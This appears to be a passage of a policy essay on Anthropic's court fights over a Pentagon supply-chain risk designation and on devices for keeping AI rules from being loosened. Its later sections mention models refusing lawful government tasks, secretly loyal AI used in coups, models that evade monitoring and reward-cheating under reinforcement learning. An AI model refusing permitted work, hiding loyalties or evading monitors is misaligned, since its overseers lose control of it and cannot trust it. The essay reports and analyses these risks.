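Lin concluded that the stated reasons looked like a pretext. Michael's memo was dated one business day after Hegseth publicly announced the result. The government also kept working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which would be odd if officials feared sabotage.

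Anthropic lost one claim entirely. Lin held that it had not shown that Trump lacked statutory or constitutional authority to order all agencies to stop using its products. She still blocked agencies from carrying out his order because of the retaliation and the lack of due process. A similar order might therefore stand if a president gave proper notice and acted for reasons unrelated to speech.

Lin granted a permanent injunction and refused to delay it for even a week. The injunction doesn't require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the Pentagon may still lawfully end its contracts.

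### The D.C. Circuit disagrees

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) came out four weeks later. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation under the 2018 law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word implied bad intent because it followed "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the same list. Katsas gave it a neutral meaning, under which Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic's motives did not matter under this reading, and Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" (RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026)).

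The law is broad on this reading, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The Pentagon must still find that a national security risk exists, but the court gave it wide latitude to decide that.

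MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's concern that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. He cited occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests, and a disagreement about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

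Lin had given these events much less weight. The refusals she discussed happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the overseas operation, but nobody tried to stop the use of Claude, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

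The Pentagon's concern about refusals is reasonable in principle, because people could die if a model declines a task in combat. But the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before deploying it, and a deployed version does not change, so testing should catch many unwanted refusals, though probably not all. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply new versions.

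The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had given the company due process by promptly explaining the exclusion and letting the company contest it afterwards. It rejected the free speech claim because it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's views on AI policy.

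Henderson thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". This is the dissent's most important point for other developers, because the threat of designation could make a company give up a safety term without anyone outside the negotiation knowing.

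The two decisions interpret different statutes, so their legal conclusions can both stand, but their accounts of the government's motive are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit found that they wanted a supplier that imposed no restrictions.

### What the lawsuits protected

Lin's injunction protects most of Anthropic's business. Civilian agencies cannot carry out Trump's order, and a defence contractor can use Claude for work unrelated to the military. Anthropic obtained the preliminary version only 17 days after it sued, before many worried customers had time to leave.

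The D.C. Circuit's decision leaves the Pentagon's own exclusion of Anthropic in place, so contractors still cannot use the company's products in their work for the Pentagon. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to treat the restrictions as active. The court took 200 days to rule. It had refused to suspend the designation, so the Pentagon did not have to wait for the decision, and its 180-day period for removing Claude ended on about 1 September, more than three weeks before the ruling.

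Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

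In California, the government appealed against Lin's preliminary injunction in April, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. By mid-October, lawyers had reported no further steps in California, and it is unclear whether the government has since appealed against the final ruling.

There was no public sign of a settlement by early December. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That complaint does not match other accounts. RedState, which is sympathetic to the administration, reported that Anthropic had allowed Claude's use in weapons development, and Lin found that the company had kept only two restrictions.

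Anthropic originally wanted a Pentagon contract containing both limits, which no court could have given it. The lawsuits reduced the consequences of refusing to drop the limits, but they did not restrict what the Pentagon does with other companies' models.

### When pressure becomes unlawful coercion

The Supreme Court has long distinguished between officials' attempts to persuade and their threats. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited to ask what they had done in response. One distributor stopped selling the listed titles. The Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the commission had only made threats and had no power to ban a book.

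In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun rights group alleged that New York's chief financial regulator had pressed insurers to drop it. She allegedly told one insurer, Lloyd's, that she would overlook unrelated violations if it did so. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this conduct, if true, violated the First Amendment, because officials may criticise a group's views but may not use their power over other companies to punish the group for them.

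Hegseth's order to contractors resembles both cases, because he used the Pentagon's power over other companies to isolate one he had publicly attacked. Lin cited *Vullo* in rejecting the government's argument that a dispute over business terms cannot involve protected speech.

But these precedents protect speech, and a limit on military use is mainly a condition of sale. The government can normally insist on the contract terms it wants and buy elsewhere if a supplier refuses. It has less freedom to punish a contractor for speaking out on public issues, although courts weigh the contractor's rights against the government's needs as a customer. Lin decided that this test, which is more lenient toward the government, did not apply because barring contractors from unrelated business went far beyond managing a contract. She added that Anthropic would have won under it anyway.

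Suppose another developer refuses the "all lawful uses" clause in private and never mentions it publicly. If the Pentagon declines to buy its model, the developer has no obvious legal claim. If the Pentagon also bars contractors from all business with it, the developer can argue, as Anthropic did, that no statute permits this. It would struggle to argue that the ban was retaliation for its speech, because it had said nothing in public. The First Amendment therefore gives more protection to a company that makes its dispute public, although doing so may anger the officials it is negotiating with.

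A developer that refuses quietly has to rely on procurement law and due process for protection. Anthropic's two cases suggest that the strength of that protection depends heavily on which statute the government uses. Officials who want to exclude a domestic supplier now have good reason to use the 2018 law, unless the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court narrows it.

### What other developers accepted

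Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised the concerns Anthropic had. Within hours of the orders against Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The agreement allows use for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI said it had kept three limits of its own: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions.

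The contract extracts OpenAI published rely mostly on existing law. For example, they bar the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's directive on such weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban the weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. OpenAI said the contract fixes the standards as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen them, but the published wording does not make this obvious. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause in March against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, which is closer to the limit Anthropic wanted.

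OpenAI also said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety systems and involve employees with security clearances. If these technical safeguards work as described, OpenAI could notice a prohibited use, which Anthropic could not do. Amodei dismissed them as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press. He was criticising a rival hours after losing the Pentagon's business, and he may not have seen the full contract.

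Technical safeguards may also be more open to challenge under the 2018 law than a written promise. If training Claude to refuse a task counts as manipulation, a filter that blocks a Pentagon request to an OpenAI model probably does too. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's arrangement, so it has no reason to argue this now, but it could if the two later disagreed.

Google reached an agreement for classified work in April 2026. According to press reports, it allows "any lawful government purpose". It states that Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. If the reports are accurate, the limits are closer to a statement of intent than a rule Google can enforce. xAI had accepted all lawful uses in February without announcing comparable limits. In May the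 Pentagon announced agreements for lawful use on classified networks with a wider group of companies, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia.

Competition weakened Anthropic's position. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, do without the best models or try to compel a company to supply one. Because several rivals were willing to sell, Anthropic's refusal could keep Claude out of these uses, but the Pentagon could use a rival's model instead.

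### Who should set the limits

The government mainly argues that elected officials and their appointees should make military policy. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. A military that depended on several suppliers, each with its own forbidden uses, could also struggle to plan.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, gives a more measured version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael's account of the negotiations supports that concern. He testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested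 the Pentagon could call the company in real time to request an exception to a limit, which could leave a commander waiting for permission during an attack.

Anthropic replied that it agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it had never objected to a particular operation. It was declining to sell Claude for two uses, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It objected to autonomous weapons mostly because it thought the technology was not yet reliable enough to be safe. A manufacturer can similarly refuse to certify an engine for a certain speed without taking over military decisions. The comparison fits mass surveillance less well, because Claude might be quite capable of it and Anthropic objected partly because of what it could do to democracy.

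The government is right that a supplier should not be able to interrupt an operation, but it did not need a designation to prevent that. It could have refused any clause requiring a call to Anthropic, tested the models for refusals, or switched suppliers. Its argument also supports rules made by elected officials better than a clause that adds no rules beyond existing law. Much of what counts as lawful in this field depends on directives and legal opinions that the executive branch writes, sometimes in secret. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the Pentagon can therefore loosen some limits on its use of AI without asking its suppliers or Congress.

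Congress could resolve much of the conflict by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. A contract for all lawful uses would then include those limits, and the Pentagon could not avoid them by changing suppliers.

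## Ways to make a rule harder to loosen, and what they cost

If Congress wrote limits on military AI into law, a later Congress could repeal them like any other statute. Lawmakers and companies have several ways to make a rule last longer. Each prevents some kinds of loosening but not others, and most also make a bad rule harder to fix.

### Supermajorities and waiting periods

A supermajority requirement lets a minority block a formal change. It doesn't prevent weak enforcement, and a dominant actor can sometimes get round it by choosing when to hold the vote. Germany's constitution limits government borrowing, and amending it requires two-thirds of the votes in both chambers of parliament. In February 2025 voters elected a new lower house in which two parties likely to block more borrowing for defence held just over a third of the seats. The parties preparing to govern took their amendment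 to the old house, which could still meet until the new one convened. It passed on 18 March with 512 votes, 23 more than it needed. This was lawful, but the amendment might well have failed in the new house a week later. A company with a threshold like Anthropic's 85% could try something similar by issuing shares to friendly holders before a vote.

A waiting period gives opponents time to organise. Sweden's parliament amends the constitution by passing the same text twice with a general election in between, so voters can remove the amendment's supporters before the second vote.

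A required delay can also protect a developer from threats. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who cannot concede is harder to coerce. The Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to drop its limits on military use. If Anthropic's charter had required 60 days' public notice first, the company could not have met the deadline, and the Pentagon would have had less reason to issue the ultimatum. It might still have punished Anthropic as a warning to others. A waiting period is also most harmful when a rule is doing damage and needs urgent repair.

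### An outsider's consent

A golden share gives its holder a veto over certain decisions, however small the holder's financial stake. Steward-owned companies use golden shares to protect their purpose. In 2018 the owners of Ecosia, a German search engine that spends its profits on planting trees, gave the Purpose Foundation a veto over any sale of the company. The foundation has no financial reason to approve a sale.

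This kind of share can stop a sale or a charter amendment, but not an informal change in how the company behaves. The dominant actor can also press the holder to agree, or avoid the listed decisions, for instance by licensing the technology to a new company instead of selling the old one.

A veto holder may also have its own agenda. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the US government received a golden share that gave it a say over plant closures. That September, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, but reversed the decision after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick objected. The workers probably benefited, but a company may have to pay for an activity it considers wasteful. If the government held a golden share in an AI developer, one administration could use it to defend safety rules, and the next could approve other company decisions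 in exchange for the removal of those rules. A private foundation would have less reason to do that, but fewer resources to resist a powerful company.

### A court's approval

A consent decree is a settlement that a judge turns into a court order, so neither side can loosen it without persuading the judge. The leading case on changing one is *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). In 1979, officials in Boston agreed to build a jail with one inmate per cell. The number of inmates outgrew the plans, and Sheriff Robert Rufo asked to put two men in some cells. The Supreme Court held that a party seeking a change must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly and that its proposal is suited to the new circumstances. Ordinarily, the party cannot rely on events it anticipated when it signed.

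That comes close to separating corrections from evasions. Suppose a developer has promised in a decree to run a particular test before each release. If researchers show that the test no longer measures anything useful, a judge could let the developer substitute a better one. If the developer asks to be excused because a rival is about to overtake it, the judge should refuse, because anyone signing such a promise would have foreseen rivals.

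A decree still depends on someone who wants to enforce it. In January 2025 the US Justice Department and Minneapolis agreed on a decree to reform the city's police. Before the judge had approved it, the new administration asked him to dismiss the case, and he did in May. Part of the reform survived because a separate agreement with Minnesota's human rights agency, which a state court oversees, still bound the city. The main drawback of a decree is that a judge who may know little about the subject has to supervise it, sometimes for decades.

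### Promises not to go backwards

In their trade agreement of December 2020, the EU and Britain each promised not to weaken their labour and environmental protections below the levels in force at the end of that year in a way that would affect trade or investment between them. Lawyers call this a non-regression clause. It also covers failure to enforce existing protections effectively, which loosens rules without amending them and so would escape a veto over amendments. Either side can take a complaint to a panel of experts, and can eventually suspend some of its own obligations if the other side ignores a finding against it.

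The condition about trade gives a government room to loosen its rules. In 2017 a panel under a different agreement, between the United States and Central American countries, found that Guatemala had failed to enforce labour law at several workplaces. It still rejected the American complaint, because the United States had not proved a sustained failure that affected trade. Under a clause like this, a government that wanted to loosen AI rules could argue that any harm was domestic and did not affect trade.

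Several US states could agree never to reduce their incident reporting or whistleblower protection requirements for AI developers below today's level. But a fixed baseline would not rise as models became more dangerous. Legislators may also write a weaker rule if they know they cannot withdraw it, much as OpenAI's lawyers seem to have preferred "may" to "will" in the company's framework once California could enforce it.

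### Triggers that need no vote

An automatic trigger can restore a rule even when decision-makers can't agree to restore it. In 2015 the UN Security Council lifted sanctions on Iran as part of a nuclear deal. Restoring them would normally have required a vote that Russia or China could veto. Instead, if a party to the deal reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them, so the trigger did not secure everyone's compliance.

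Triggers guard mainly against officials who would rather do nothing. In Utah's acne pilot, for example, a severe injury means that a physician must again review every prescription in advance. Triggers can also counter drift, as in Washington state, which has adjusted its minimum wage for inflation every year since 2001.

A dominant actor can evade a trigger by controlling the measurement that sets it off. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depended on Anthropic's own declaration, which may have come months late. Triggers also cause false alarms, and people who have to stop valuable work for several of them will want to raise the threshold.

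### Change logs, trackers and whistleblowers

Other measures expose the loosening of a rule without blocking it. They discourage loosening by making it more damaging to the reputation of those responsible, which works only if somebody notices the change and customers, staff or voters care about it.

Public change logs can be easy to overlook. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised the company for dropping its promise about ASL-4. The article did not at first mention that Anthropic had recorded the change in a marked-up PDF linked from its version history. A company that writes its own summary of changes can put a significant one where even an interested journalist misses it.

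Outside trackers can catch changes that a company does not announce. The Midas Project monitors AI companies' policy pages for changes, and Open Terms Archive does the same for the terms of many online services. Software can easily compare two versions of a page, but it cannot detect that a company has begun to interpret the same sentence differently or has stopped running a test.

Employees can notice both. SB 53 protects some of them when they report violations, and the EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. Companies can discourage such reports. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It abandoned the practice after journalists revealed it.

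### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators access to internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can examine this material privately and publish their conclusions. The table gives the main terms of five arrangements.

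| Evaluator | Access | The company's remaining powers |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly; withhold customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of a Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Refuse permission to publish |
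| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Redact confidential information, including evidence; choose which employees the team can talk to freely |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations | Approve the staff; refuse further access; request redactions; bar publication of results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Limit access to what the two sides have agreed |

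Anthropic has no veto over METR's findings, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, and there is no report that it can delay them. OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication, according to the terms in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Goodfire, the fourth assessor at OpenAI, studies how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

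OpenAI also has unusual control over whether Apollo Research can publish what it learns from conversations. Apollo may publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, though readers still don't learn the information itself. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to disclose such limits as essential.

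Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November review of automated research. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to a METR statement that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. METR conceded that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. That is still better than relying on Anthropic's judgement alone, and METR did publish a finding that was awkward for Anthropic.

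The most damaging restriction in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is probably that Transluce cannot publicly discuss internal-only models. The attack on Hugging Face happened during internal testing, so these are the models the public most needs information about. Transluce will still give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, which seems to have little staff of its own and could use the help.

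Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say over much of its scope. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise of employee-like access, but welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them. Both points are fair. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and can report which access requests the company refused, so the terms allow some independence. But either company could end its programme by not renewing it, and no amendment or public vote would make the change visible. A legal duty to hire auditors, as in Illinois, would make it much harder for a company to end the audits.

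### Whether a legislature should bind the next one

Entrenchment lets a current majority restrict future ones. British and American lawyers have long held that a legislature cannot bind its successors by ordinary statute. The US Supreme Court accepted this principle in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), although it also ruled that Georgia could not take back land an earlier legislature had sold.

In Britain, a supermajority requirement set by statute can achieve little, because Parliament can override it with a later act passed by simple majority. Under a 2011 act, the House of Commons could generally call an early election only if two-thirds of its members, or 434, voted for one. Boris Johnson's government won only 299 votes for an early election on 28 October 2019. The next day, the Commons passed a short bill that set an election date regardless of the act. The bill needed only a simple majority,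 though 438 members voted for it.

In *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule challenged the traditional rule that a legislature cannot bind its successors. They argued that the rule has no good basis in the US Constitution and that courts should enforce entrenched statutes. Legislatures already bind their successors in other ways, such as by borrowing money, signing long contracts or demolishing buildings. Undoing some of these decisions is harder than winning a two-thirds vote. Entrenchment could also let legislatures make credible commitments, so that companies and citizens could plan around policies they expected to last.

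John Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky replied in 2003 that each Congress should have the same power to legislate as the one before it. If Posner and Vermeule were right, a party about to lose an election could lock in its programme by a single vote. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, in *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003), objected mainly to the imbalance of letting a bare majority require a two-thirds vote from every later legislature. They argued that a rule deserves supermajority protection only if a supermajority adopted it.

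The comparison with contracts is weak because a government that regrets a contract can usually pay compensation and leave, whereas a majority cannot pay to get out of an entrenched statute. The symmetry requirement addresses much of the worry about a desperate outgoing party, but it does not help when a broad majority makes a sincere mistake, which is a serious risk with a technology that changes as fast as AI.

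### Thresholds that go out of date

California and New York both define the most powerful models by a fixed threshold of 10^26 computing operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than this in training, many of them far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. If California counts operations the way Anthropic does, SB 53's duty to publish a risk summary at release would not cover most of those models. Anthropic would still need a safety framework as long as it had trained one model above the threshold.

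SB 53 dates from September 2025, and its threshold began to miss important models almost immediately. Legislators can fix this with an ordinary amendment. If the law had required a two-thirds vote for any change, a minority could have kept the outdated threshold in place, which would have benefited the developers that the voting requirement was meant to restrain.

A better design would entrench the rule's purpose and make its numerical limit easy to tighten. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, comes close. If consensus fails, its members can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI law could let an agency lower a computing threshold by itself but require an act of the legislature to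 raise it.

Even this works only if computing power remains a useful measure. If small models become dangerous, lowering the threshold far enough to catch them would also burden developers of harmless ones. The agency would then need the power to choose another measure, which would give it much more discretion and give companies a stronger reason to lobby it.

### When the dominant actor controls the enforcers

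Most of these devices fail when the actor they restrain also controls the people who would enforce them. A president who directs the prosecutors, for example, can reduce the chance of a penalty to almost zero. It helps if state attorneys general, private plaintiffs and foreign regulators can also act as enforcers, but a national government can put pressure on all of them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a version of this problem in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation, with shares open to investors around the world. The host government would keep great power over such a company and could even seize it. Bostrom relies on familiar property and corporate law, and on wide foreign ownership, to make seizure less likely. Other countries would share in the profits and have reason to defend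 their investors.

Foreign ownership would certainly make a seizure more expensive, but perhaps not enough to deter a government. In 2014 arbitrators in The Hague ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of Yukos, an oil company it had expropriated. Russia refused to pay, and the shareholders have had to pursue its assets in other countries. A government that expected AGI to bring a decisive military advantage would probably accept a bill of that size. Shareholders' claims also protect their money rather than the safety rules, which might disappear even if the shareholders were fully compensated.

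Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone trying to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough of them may refuse to make the attempt fail. If AI systems replaced those people, a leader could seize power without their cooperation. The danger is greatest if the systems are loyal to one person, if someone has hidden such a loyalty in them, or if a small group has exclusive access to the strongest models.

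The three researchers recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders audit them for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions. They want governments to require military AI to obey the law and to avoid relying on a single developer. These safeguards could work without a prosecutor or judge, because they are meant to make refusal possible again within the system itself. But a leader who controls the developer could order it to retrain the model, so changes to a model's loyalties would need approval from people the leader could not easily replace.

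American law may also discourage such training. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, a company that taught a military model to refuse unlawful orders might risk exclusion if the Pentagon decided the refusals endangered national security. The Pentagon's concern would be legitimate, because a model could mistake a lawful order for an unlawful one. Soldiers make that mistake too, but armies still teach them to refuse manifestly illegal orders.

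### Limits agreed between AI companies

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone (*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026). Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence can exceed human ability, with evidence of adequate safeguards before each step. They argue that shared standards would stop careful companies from losing ground to careless ones.

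Altman and Brockman named no number, no enforcer and no procedure for changing a limit. They wrote that limits can evolve as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow, but left open who would decide that this had happened. The answer would determine how binding the limits were:

- If each company sets its own limit, the limit is a published policy that the company can raise alone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reads Pachocki's proposal this way.
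- If every company must agree to a change, none can loosen the limit alone, but one reluctant company can also block a stricter limit.
- If a majority decides, the companies that most want to go faster could outvote the rest.
- If an outside body decides, the companies lose control of the limit, provided that they cannot choose or replace its members.

Any firm agreement between competitors to hold back their products might also violate antitrust law, so the companies could need help from Congress. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman has linked the idea to the White House accord. However, nobody can enforce the accord directly.

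The temptation to break a limit would also grow over time. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from fully using, so a company that broke the limit could catch up very quickly. Suppose there is no fine, breaking the limit would cost a developer $55 million in reputation, and each month of unused progress adds $5 million to the gain from breaking it. After 11 months, the developer would gain more by breaking its promise than by keeping it.

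OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. If a model gives the correct next word or word fragment a typical probability of one in four, its perplexity is four, and lower is better. Formally, perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th correct fragment, out of N. Larsen and colleagues show how a developer could cheat. A model that never used the letter Z would give some correct fragments a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but perhaps not subtler ones.

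Kaplan mainly objects that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model afterwards. IT之家 gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models. Loss is closely related to perplexity, and a lower loss is also better.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

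A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warned that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to cheat. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the delay to find better training methods.

Models would therefore keep improving under a fixed limit. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that models of constant perplexity had improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models. At that rate, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months under the limit, with a plausible range of 16 to 34. Ivanov doubts that the result applies directly to the leading companies' private models, which might improve faster if reinforcement learning became the only way to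 make progress.

Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, with a reasonable third party as judge. It would slow progress somewhat, and the companies could add other limits later. Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models' capabilities, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model internally to build its successor. His package would be harder to game than a single number but would leave more to interpretation. The evaluators already working inside both companies are the obvious candidates to interpret it, but for now the companies choose them and decide how much they see.
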